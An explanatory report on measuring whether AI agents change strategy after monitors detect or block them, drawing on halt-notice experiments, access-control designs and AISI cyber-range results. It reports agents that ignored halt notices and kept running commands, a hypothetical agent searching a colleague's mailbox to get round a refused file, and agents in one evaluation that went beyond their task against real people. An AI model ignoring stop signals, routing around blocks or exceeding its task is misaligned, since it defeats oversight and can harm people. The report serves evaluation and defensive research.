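# Measuring whether AI agents change strategy after being detected or blocked

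## What does it mean for a model to adapt to monitoring?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or requesting files, and reading the results. Businesses give agents real credentials and let them work for long stretches without a person checking each step. Often the checker is instead a permission rule, an intrusion alarm, or a second model that reads the agent's commands as they arrive. Any person, program or model in that role is a monitor. When a monitor steps in partway through a task, the agent may give up, repeat itself, ask for help or try something else.

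A model adapts to monitoring when a sign that it has been detected or blocked causes it to change strategy within a single attempt at a task. This matters to people who defend computer networks, because an intruder who changes course after tripping an alarm is harder to remove than one who carries on. It also matters to AI developers, who rely on monitors to keep their own agents within bounds. Researchers must decide what counts as adaptation before they can measure it, which is harder than it seems.

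### Agents, episodes and context

On its own, a language model only produces text. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software that collects information from the outside world, puts it into a form the model can read, and carries out the commands in the model's output. One continuous attempt at a task is an episode, and the full record of its actions and observations is a trajectory. Researchers usually call episodes "runs" when counting them in a result.

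During an episode the model's context, meaning the text it reads before it produces each action, normally includes what has happened so far. In symbols, the action at step $t$ is a draw from

$$\pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, h_t), \qquad h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the task, $h_t$ is the list of earlier actions and observations, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Nothing that happens in the episode alters $\theta$. But $h_t$ gets longer at every step, and the probabilities of the next action depend on it. If a server refuses a request at step 6, the refusal is in the context at step 7, and the model can respond to it as it responds to any other text.

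Researchers call this in-context learning, and *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, where training updates store the information in the model itself. In related work, *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a frozen model whose behaviour shifts between episodes as its context accumulates earlier trajectories and the reward each one earned. This difference matters for monitoring because an agent that starts with a transcript of an earlier episode in which it was caught has already been warned, so any caution it shows is part of its initial plan, whereas adaptation within an episode starts from something the agent discovers while working.

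A model also doesn't reliably adjust just because the relevant information is in its context. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game with no monitor. The model moves around a grid, seeing only a small part of it at a time, and must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. At each step it receives a short history of its own actions and a log of notable events, such as a move that failed because the player slipped. During an episode, the game's "weather" can change how reliable actions are every 25 steps, and the player may be moved to a different place every 50 steps. With every disturbance active, the best of five models escaped in 50% of episodes on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. Some models settled too early on a theory of how the game worked, or failed to recalibrate after a shift even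 though the log had recorded it.

### From signal to response

A test of adaptation to monitoring has to capture a sequence of five steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. A detection signal reaches it. This is anything in the episode that tells the agent a monitor has noticed or blocked it. The signal may be explicit, like a message citing a policy, or indirect, like an account that worked a minute ago and now does not.
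3. The model infers a cause.
4. It changes its plan or keeps it.
5. The task succeeds, fails or comes to an early end.

The trajectory shows the actions, the signal and the outcome, but it shows what the model inferred from the signal only where the model writes its reasoning down. This is a problem because most signals have several possible causes. An account may stop working because a defender locked it, because a password expired or because the network is down, and the sensible next step is different in each case.

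Inferring that a monitor is present, saying so, and acting on it are three different things. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports an experiment in which saying and acting diverged. Agents logged in to a server to run a harmless health check (disk space, memory, load, busiest processes) and write a summary. After the first or second command, a notice asked any automated agent to halt. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the halt runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never mentioned the notice in the 20 runs where it was in the output, but mentioned it in all 20 runs where it came as a message. They stopped in none of the 40 runs, and ran between two and three further commands on average, which was roughly enough to finish the health check. By contrast, when the notice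 was in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned it in 19 of 20 runs and stopped in 16.

These models are well behind the agents of late 2026, so the rates are dated, but the scoring method has dated less. Munirathinam recorded separately whether agents acknowledged the halt and whether they stopped. A single score would not have distinguished agents that overlooked the halt from those that reported it and carried on.

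Even two scores don't measure the inference itself. In the first 20 runs the models didn't mention the notice, and Munirathinam takes this as a sign that they skimmed past it. That is plausible, but a model could also register a notice and leave it out of its summary. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It studied a related belief, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and found only a weak link between signs of that belief in the models' internal activity and what the models wrote. The paper's scale for judging written output also runs from no awareness through explicit awareness to "strategic adaptation", which seems to treat acting on a belief as a stronger way of stating it. An agent that changes course without mentioning the belief is hard to place on that scale.

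### A refused file

Suppose an office agent has to summarize a department's travel spending. It requests last year's expense spreadsheet from a shared folder and gets an "access denied" message. The finance team may have restricted the spreadsheet because it names individual employees, somebody may have forgotten to add the agent to the access list, or the server may have had a temporary error.

The agent might stop and report that it could not finish. This change of plan counts as adaptation if the refusal caused it. Stopping is safe, but not very helpful if one question would have resolved the problem. Asking the user for access or advice is also adaptation, and is probably the best response in most offices.

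An agent that repeats a refused request has not adapted, because its plan is the same as before the refusal. Retrying once makes sense if a temporary server error may have caused the refusal, but retrying forty times does not.

The agent might also look for another source. If it turns to the department's public annual report, it has found a legitimate way to do the job. But if it searches a colleague's mailbox for a copy of the same spreadsheet, it has defeated the purpose of the refusal. Both count as adaptation, because the term describes what an agent did, not whether it was acceptable. Both trajectories also show a refused request followed by a successful one elsewhere, so telling them apart requires knowing what the refusal was for.

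Designers of permission systems already treat such refusals as routine. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, present an access-control framework for agents and expect denials during normal operation, either because the user has not yet granted a permission or because the agent is exploring its options. Their framework offers four modes for what happens next, which the developer sets in the agent's standing instructions:

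- In "Ask" mode the agent requests the missing permission from the user.
- In "Skip" mode it suggests a workaround that avoids the restricted resource, or asks how to proceed.
- In "Infer" mode a language model works out which permissions the task needs, and the user approves them or does not.
- In "YOLO" mode the system grants the inferred permissions itself, and the agent retries until the request goes through. Sharma and Grossman say plainly that this mode offers no security beyond a log of what happened.

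These modes make trajectories harder to interpret. An agent that asks for access may be following a standing instruction, in which case its behaviour shows little about what the model would do without one. Under the YOLO setting, a repeated request eventually succeeds because the permissions change, though the agent does nothing differently. A better outcome after a block is therefore not enough to show a change of strategy.

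The signal may not have caused the change in behavior. The office agent might have gone to the annual report anyway, as the next item on its list. A single run cannot settle this, partly because models usually pick their outputs with some randomness, so two runs of the same task can differ by chance. Settling it requires comparing many runs whose histories contain the signal with many whose histories are similar but lack it. Munirathinam's experiment had such a control. Without the halt notice, every agent ran the health check to the end, so the early stops by Gemini 2.5 Flash count as responses to the notice.

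### Stealth, error recovery and evaluation awareness

Stealth means completing a task without being noticed. An agent instructed to keep a low profile may do so from its first command, before any monitor has reacted. Such an agent has planned ahead but has nothing to adapt to yet. An agent that is good at stealth may still adapt poorly after an alarm, because its plan assumed there would be none, while a noisier agent may respond well. A test in which the agent is never caught can therefore measure stealth but not adaptation.

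Ordinary error recovery more closely resembles adaptation to monitoring. Agents constantly meet missing files, mistyped commands and connections that time out, and a competent agent works around them. All the disruptions in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game are of this kind, because the player deals with slips and changes in the weather but nobody is watching. But a block often reaches the agent through the same channel as a fault and has the same immediate effect. If the office agent would have switched to the annual report just as readily after a "file not found" message, then the finance team's rule played no special part in the switch, which shows only that the agent can cope with a missing file.

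On a loose reading, a model adapts to monitoring if it changes its plan in any way after a block. On a stricter reading, the change has to depend on the obstacle being a block, so that an equally inconvenient fault would have led to something else. The strict reading is closer to what defenders and developers worry about, but it is harder to establish. Comparing blocked runs with unobstructed ones, as Munirathinam did, shows that the signal made a difference, but not whether a plain fault would have made the same difference. This problem is mild for a halt notice, because the notice breaks nothing and an agent that stops can only be responding to its content. It is serious for a refused file or a locked account, because these also get in the way of the agent's task.

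Evaluation awareness, which Heidari and colleagues studied, is a model's belief about whether it is in a test or in real use. This is separate from whether a monitor has noticed it. The office agent may believe its job is real and know that the finance system logs every request, while another agent may suspect from the start that it is being tested and never receive a detection signal. The two can still be hard to tell apart, because an agent that takes a refusal to be part of a test may be responding to an evaluator it imagines.

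### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young roughly define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A model's propensities are its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to instruct someone in making a biological weapon but decline to do so. Propensities can also affect ordinary scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capability profiles and found that differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance.

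An agent that stops at the refused file may therefore have been unable to think of another source, or it may have been able to but stopped anyway. To measure capability, a tester would tell the agent to continue past obstacles and make clear that it has permission, so that a failure is more likely to reflect lack of skill. To measure propensity, the tester would give the agent an ordinary task without that encouragement and watch what it does.

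The wording of a task can substantially change an agent's behaviour without changing its ability. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, agents had to check the disk space on a server that displayed a notice prohibiting automated access. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs. When its instructions added that the owner had authorised the check, it withdrew in only one of five, though it was able to check the disk under both wordings. GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time under both. Five runs is very few, and in a later batch of 20 without the authorisation GPT-4o withdrew only 15 times, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. Munirathinam points out that going ahead was arguably the right response to a real authorisation, so a tester who scored every continuation after a notice as defiance would mark some correct behaviour as wrong.

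Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that asking a model what it would do in a situation is a poor guide to its behaviour, though it is much easier than testing the model as an agent. A questionnaire gives the model a short, tidy description and a few options, while an agent at work has to pick the relevant facts out of emails, files and logs, and has tools to act on them. They concede that the evidence so far is preliminary. Their argument applies with some force to monitoring, because the description would tell the model that there is a monitor and that it blocked the last command, which an agent at work has to figure out for itself.

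### Two settings

In one setting, an attacker uses an agent inside someone else's network, where defenders watch for intrusions and can lock accounts or disconnect machines. Evaluators imitate parts of this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising multi-step attacks. They mainly want to know whether the agent can adapt, because a malicious user will instruct it to keep going.

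In the other setting, a developer monitors its own agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes the usual arrangement. Alongside traditional security and network monitoring, a language model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and the developer uses such monitors to block actions before they cause harm. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that detection can also trigger human review, and lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor should catch. Propensity matters most here because nobody has told the agent to get past the monitor. Capability still matters because it determines how much harm a bad tendency could cause.

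An agent needs much the same skill on a cyber range and in an office. It has to interpret an ambiguous signal, work out what caused it and plan accordingly. A model that does this well on a cyber range can presumably do it in an office, although someone would have to test whether the skill transfers. A developer could not sensibly want to remove this skill, because an agent that cannot tell a policy decision from a server fault cannot respect the policy. It will keep repeating its request or turn to the colleague's mailbox without realising that anyone might object.

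The desired behaviour depends on who is judging the agent. Defenders of a network would like an intruding agent to give up or make mistakes. A security tester hired by the network's owner would like it to adapt as a skilled attacker might, because otherwise the exercise makes the defences look stronger than they are. A developer wants its own agent to stop, ask, or take a permitted route, and fears that it will instead pursue the forbidden aim by a path the monitor does not cover.

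The two settings also differ in who controls the agent's next turn. Munirathinam tested a program that sat between the model and its tools and ended the episode as soon as a halt notice appeared. It stopped six models in all 120 runs, while the same models stopped on their own in 28 of 120. A developer can install such a program around its own agent, which then has no chance to adapt. Network defenders have no access to the attacker's software. They can lock an account, but the agent reads the error message and takes another turn.

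Some testers simulate a defender while also overseeing the agent themselves. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents in one of them went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since added real-time monitoring of evaluations. In such a test, an agent may have to continue when a simulated defender blocks it but stop when the tester blocks it.

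## Why do most agentic cyber benchmarks leave it unmeasured?

Most published tests of hacking ability include nothing that detects the agent, so they can't show how it responds to detection. Their designers wanted to know whether a language model could break into a computer system at all, and for several years models mostly couldn't. Designers would have learned little by adding a defender to a task that every model already failed. When models then improved quickly, testers made the tasks longer and more intricate rather than adding a defender.

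### Question sets and hidden strings

In 2023, many cyber evaluations tested knowledge by grading a model's written answers to questions. The model took no actions, so a monitor would have had nothing to detect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) largely skipped this stage, as Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. AISI often has little time to test a new model before its release, so it wanted tests that a computer could run and grade. It commissioned its own capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) and adapted others from public competitions.

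In a CTF the agent does act. It connects to a deliberately vulnerable server on which the designers have hidden a string of characters, the flag, and it must exploit the server's weaknesses to read the string. Grading is a comparison of two strings. If $f$ is the flag and $\hat f$ is what the agent submits, the score of a run is

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat f = f, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

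and a model's success rate is the average of $s$ over its runs. The trajectory doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that goes straight to the flag scores 1, and so does an agent that gets locked out of two accounts and then finds another way in.

An all-or-nothing score also hides partial progress, which concerned AISI. Ghanem described several remedies. Testers can divide a task into checkpoints, or have a person or a program read the logs and report where the agent got stuck. A person can also offer hints between actions to see how close the model is to a solution. Anyone who reads the logs could look for responses to a block as well, but CTFs seldom block the agent. The typical task runs on a handful of small Linux systems in a flat network, where every machine can see every other. It has few false trails, and Ghanem found it very hard to find CTFs with good defensive monitoring. Ghanem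 considered this a serious gap because an agent's ability to avoid getting caught by a monitoring system was "probably the first thing" to check when evaluating the risk.

Ghanem regarded these limits as conventions left over from the origins of CTFs, not as inherent in the format, and thought that a designer could add a monitor to an existing task. But the public tasks began as games, and Ghanem said that much of the slow exploratory work in a real attack is too boring to set for human players, even though it is probably where the most informative differences between people and models lie.

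### The tasks run out

Cybench, a public benchmark of CTF tasks, is the best-known record of what happened next. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and scores rose most steeply in the second half of 2025. Some of these scores are uncertain because models may have seen competitors' published solutions in training, and the scores of some older models include a downward correction for this. Part of the data also comes from developers' own reports on subsets of the tasks. Still, Irregular saw the same late rise on its private challenges, where models went from near zero on the hard tier in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn.

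Within months, CTFs were nearly exhausted as a test. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research institute RAND, reused challenges that RAND had earlier set for human participants. The participants had up to eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human overseers did little beyond dealing with processes that hung.

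AISI's own tasks have also become too easy to measure the best models fully. No model could complete its expert-level CTFs before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI had also been tracking progress on a set of narrow tasks by estimating how long a human expert would need for each one, then estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt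 at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the 80% task length.

This scale orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a task can take a very long time even when no one is trying to stop it. When the short tasks ran out, the obvious next step was to add longer ones.

There was also a more substantive reason to lengthen the tests. In late 2025, Irregular offered an explanation for why models that solved so many puzzles were not breaking into real networks by themselves. It said they usually got individual commands right but struggled to hold a plan together over thousands of steps, keep track of what they had learned about a network, and switch approach when a path was closed. By the last of these, Irregular mostly meant recovering from technical failures and dead ends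 rather than adapting to monitoring, and a tester can study that kind of recovery on a network that nobody is watching.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

According to Ghanem, a cyber range differs from a CTF in that it represents a real kind of system, lets testers measure effects other than finding a hidden string, and has a layout complicated enough that the agent must backtrack and use what it learns in one part of the network in another. AISI built its ranges from full virtual machines, partly because simpler set-ups would have made it hard to include Windows or realistic network monitoring. Ghanem wanted defensive tools in the ranges so that testers could see whether an agent set them off.

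That was the ambition in February 2025. Ghanem also said that good ranges were scarce because the people who can build them are busy defending real networks, and most available ranges either train human students or date from an earlier generation of AI. The ranges on which AISI reported results in April 2026 had the complicated layouts but not the defences.

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes as it uses more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones and counts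 how many the agent reaches. Counting steps or milestones is more informative than checking for a flag because it distinguishes an agent that gets halfway from one that never starts, but it still measures only how far the agent gets.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI cautioned against concluding much from that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and so did not show what it could do in the industrial part.

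AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The new version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, though with so few attempts that gap could be partly luck.

By July AISI was using The Last Ones to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model released nearly seven months earlier. On average it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI added that trajectories alone do not show why a model stalls. It may lack the technical skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

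AISI was weighing two explanations for a stall in a range with no defender. With a defender, there would be several more. The agent might have lost an account, failed to realise that it had lost it, or realised and stopped trying. The number of completed steps would be the same in each case, so adding a defender to The Last Ones while keeping its scoring would make the results harder to interpret until someone found a way to record the defender's moves alongside the agent's.

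### AISI's case for defended ranges

In April, AISI said its ranges were easier targets than real networks because they had no active defenders, no defensive tooling, and no penalty for agents that took actions that would trigger security alerts. It concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI gave the same three caveats with its July results on open-weight models.

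Without active defenders or defensive tools, no person or program locks an account or disconnects a machine during a run. Even if a range logs suspicious activity, an alert that carries no penalty and changes nothing else in the episode never reaches the agent. The agent can't distinguish a run that sets off two hundred silent alerts from one that sets off none.

AISI's main argument for adding defences, however, was that it expected ranges without them to stop being hard enough to distinguish the most capable models or show trends. If one model succeeds 95% of the time and another 99%, a tester needs many runs to detect the difference, and if both always succeed, the results show no difference. AISI therefore planned ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects intrusions on individual machines.

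Sperisen and colleagues reached a similar view, but acknowledged that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. An undefended range is the same for every model. That consistency is very useful for comparing models over time, and it probably helps explain why benchmark builders have been slow to give it up. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a multi-range benchmark released in June, also started from the complaint that isolated CTFs cannot show whether AI systems can carry out realistic attacks, but it aimed to address a shortage of ranges that other researchers could obtain and rerun, with results that a program can verify.

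Builders can make a range difficult again without making it a test of adaptation. Before the agent starts, they can fix the weaknesses they used to plant, encrypt the traffic and restrict the administrators' accounts. These measures make the network harder to enter, but it still does not change its behaviour when attacked. AISI's next major range was harder mainly in this way.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its defences. The company's corporate, management and research systems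 sit in three separately administered groups. Staff use single sign-on, administrators do privileged work from a dedicated workstation, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The machines also run endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on a computer and can act against it.

The larger difference from earlier ranges was that AISI planted no route for the agent to find. The Last Ones has a chain of deliberate weaknesses, so its designers know in advance that a solution exists and what it looks like. In Zero Energy, the agent received only an objective and administrative control of the research systems.

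Three OpenAI models attempted the Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, though AISI allowed that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

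The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, whereas the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

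The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. They treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses about how its services behaved, designing experiments to check them, combining findings from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools.

Several conditions limit how far these results apply to a real company. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. That suits a test of capability, but it doesn't show what the released model would do. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and gave the agents no internet access. Its software patches dated from before September 2026. AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked poorly on its virtual machines.

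A configuration error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. The 23 successful runs are therefore better evidence of the agents' ability to move through a hardened network than of their ability to get into one from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

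Zero Energy had no security team by design, and this is the condition that matters most for adaptation. It had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to incidents during any of the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours is nearly two working days, which would have given a staffed security team a fair amount of time to notice something. The runs don't show whether a team would have noticed, or what the model would have done in response.

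### What a solved range is evidence of

Zero Energy is strong evidence of persistence and planning. In late 2025 Irregular could reasonably describe long plans and recovery from dead ends as the weak points of the best models. A year later two models worked for many hours towards one goal, on a network that was not designed to guarantee a route to it, and reached it in every run they were able to finish. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might all improve on them. Losing track of the goal after a few dozen steps can no longer explain why such models fail to adapt.

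Adaptation to monitoring is a different quantity, because it is a comparison. Write $D = 1$ if a detection signal has just reached the agent and $D = 0$ if it has not, and let $h$ be the history up to that point. The effect of the signal is

$$\Delta(h) = P(\text{change of plan} \mid h, D = 1) - P(\text{change of plan} \mid h, D = 0).$$

In The Last Ones, nothing detects the agent, so $D = 0$ at every step of every run. The runs provide plenty of data for the second term but none for the first, and more runs, longer runs or better models would not change that. The benchmark can't distinguish a model that would give up at the first locked account from one that would work around it, because both can complete all 32 steps.

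Zero Energy is a less clear-cut case because it includes endpoint protection, which can stop a program or remove a file. An agent that sees its own tool disappear has received a detection signal, though an ambiguous one. Some of the experimentation that impressed AISI may have included responses to such events. But AISI counted a run as solved when the agent reached its objective, regardless of how often the software intervened. Even someone reading the logs carefully might not be able to tell which changes of approach the software caused, because the agents were constantly revising their hypotheses anyway.

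Success on harder ranges may not be a reliable proxy for handling detection well. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports almost the same scores for the two models on evasion challenges, at 52% and 51%. This is only indirect evidence, because evasion is closer to stealth than to adaptation, but it suggests that a model can become far better at getting through a network without becoming much better at going unnoticed.

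Persistence may also be worth less on a defended network. In a cyber range where nobody responds, an agent that keeps repeating a failed attack loses only time and tokens, and the attack occasionally works on a later attempt. On a network with a security team, each failed attempt also gives the defenders another chance to find the agent and shut it out.

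## What changes when a range has an active defender?

AISI's ranges lacked an active defender, which gives an attacking agent something to respond to. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran a language-model defender on simulated networks while a language-model attacker tried to break in. The attacker did much worse in most of these runs. This setup is useful for making a test harder, but it gives weaker evidence about whether agents adapt to monitoring, because the defender had usually done much of its work before there was an intruder to detect.

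### One network, attacked twice

In the study's static condition, the attacker works alone, and the network changes only when the attacker changes it. In the dynamic condition, the testers repeat the attack on the same network but add a defending agent that can read logs, change settings and respond to intrusions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the defender.

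Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. It received a starting point but no network map or passwords. The defender was either alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own hardware, or another instance of Opus 4.6.

The study used two sets of networks. MHBench is an open-source platform that builds simulated networks of 2 to 30 hosts, or machines. Without a defender, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of the 164 flags in its eight scenarios. The testers then added defenders to two of these, one with 6 hosts and one with 30, and compared three placements:

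- **Chokepoint:** one defender sits on a single host that the attacker is likely to pass through.
- **Per-machine:** every host has its own defender, and the defenders do not coordinate.
- **Host manager:** one defender has administrator rights over every host and can apply the same policy to all of them at once.

The other two networks came from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military, government and business clients. One imitates a technology company's network, and the other imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military intelligence exercise. The defender had a map of each network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start.

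The main outcome on MHBench was the number of flags the attacker captured in 60 minutes, with one flag on each host. The testers also recorded the time to the first flag and the defender's cost. On the commercial ranges, they counted the hosts the attacker gained full control of, with no fixed time limit.

### The results and the runs behind them

The MHBench rows below give the results for the per-machine and host-manager placements, which worked equally well.

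| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Enterprise, 13 hosts found | 6 and 11 hosts, in two sessions | 6 hosts, in one session of 12 h 9 min | 11 hosts, in one session of 4 h 45 min |
| Military, about 15 hosts | 3, 8, 3 and 16 hosts, in four sessions totalling about 48 h | 0 hosts, in one session of 6 h 53 min | 0 hosts, in one session of 4 h 39 min |

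Adding a defender cut flag capture from 100% to 0% on the smaller MHBench network and from 67% (20 of 30 flags) to 0% on the larger one. The paper's introduction incorrectly reports a fall from 100% to 0% on both.

Chokepoint defenders achieved much less. The attacker still took 4 of 6 flags on the small network, and between 18 and 21 on the large one, depending on the defender's location and model. The paper reports one result for each combination and no repeats, so it is hard to know how much of this is chance. With Opus 4.6 defending an employee's machine, the attacker captured one more flag than it had with no defender, which suggests that differences of a flag or two mean little.

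The paper's "defence success" figure also makes weak defender placements look more effective than they are, because it counts every flag the attacker failed to capture. A defender on the management database scored 33%, even though the attacker took the same 20 flags as before and never reached the database part of the network.

On the enterprise network, the paper reports that the defender cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%, from 11 to 6. But 11 came from the better of two undefended sessions, and the other also ended with 6, after several workstations crashed. The attacker still won against the defender, but took 12 hours 9 minutes instead of 4 hours 11 minutes. That threefold increase is for the whole session, and the attacker had already taken the decisive step, copying the domain's password data, by hour 4.5. Some of the extra time may have been unrelated to the defender. Mayoral-Vilches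 and colleagues report that in sessions longer than eight hours, the scaffold condensed the agent's history, losing passwords and scan results, and the agent then repeated work it had already done.

The fall from 16 hosts to none on the military network overstates the defender's effect. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to reach 16 hosts, including some machines outside the planned network. Its first undefended session lasted a little over four hours and yielded only 3 hosts, and a session of more than 11 hours yielded 8. The defended runs lasted under seven hours. The defender probably did help, but a fair comparison would start from well below 16.

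### The smaller defender

On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6. It finished its initial hardening (removing weaknesses and restricting access) in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus. Hardening these networks was apparently simple enough for the weaker model to do.

The commercial ranges required more judgement. On the enterprise network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus after about two hours. (The paper calls this ten times faster, but these figures give six times.) alias2-mini also removed malware that Opus had left in place, but it changed no passwords, and at hour 4 it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 hosts, the same number as in the better undefended session. The testers had written the defender's instructions for Opus and did not adjust them for alias2-mini, so a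 better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

On the military network, the attacker compromised no hosts against either defender, but for different reasons. Opus detected the attacker and blocked it. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, so it never detected the attack. Existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out instead.

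An attacker's score on a defended range therefore partly measures the defender. On the enterprise network, the same attacker took 6 hosts against one defender and 11 against the other. If two attackers had produced those numbers, each against a different defender, a reader could easily have concluded that the second attacker was much better.

### Hardening and response

The defender in this study both hardens the network and responds to intrusions, and the comparison does not separate the two. Let $Y_{\text{none}}$ be the attacker's expected score with no defender, $Y_{\text{hard}}$ its score on a network that someone has hardened and then left alone, and $Y_{\text{both}}$ its score when the defender also responds during the attack. Then

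$$Y_{\text{none}} - Y_{\text{both}} = (Y_{\text{none}} - Y_{\text{hard}}) + (Y_{\text{hard}} - Y_{\text{both}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of hardening, and the second is the effect of a live defender on an already hardened network. The study estimates only the total, because it has no runs on a hardened network without a live defender. Even the second bracket would measure the attacker's success rather than its behaviour, so an attacker that tried five sensible alternatives and failed would score the same as one that gave up.

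On MHBench, early hardening probably accounts for nearly all of the defender's effect. The host manager finished hardening the small network within 11 minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when there was no defender. Once the network was hardened, the attacker could not exploit any entry point, so the defender had little left to respond to.

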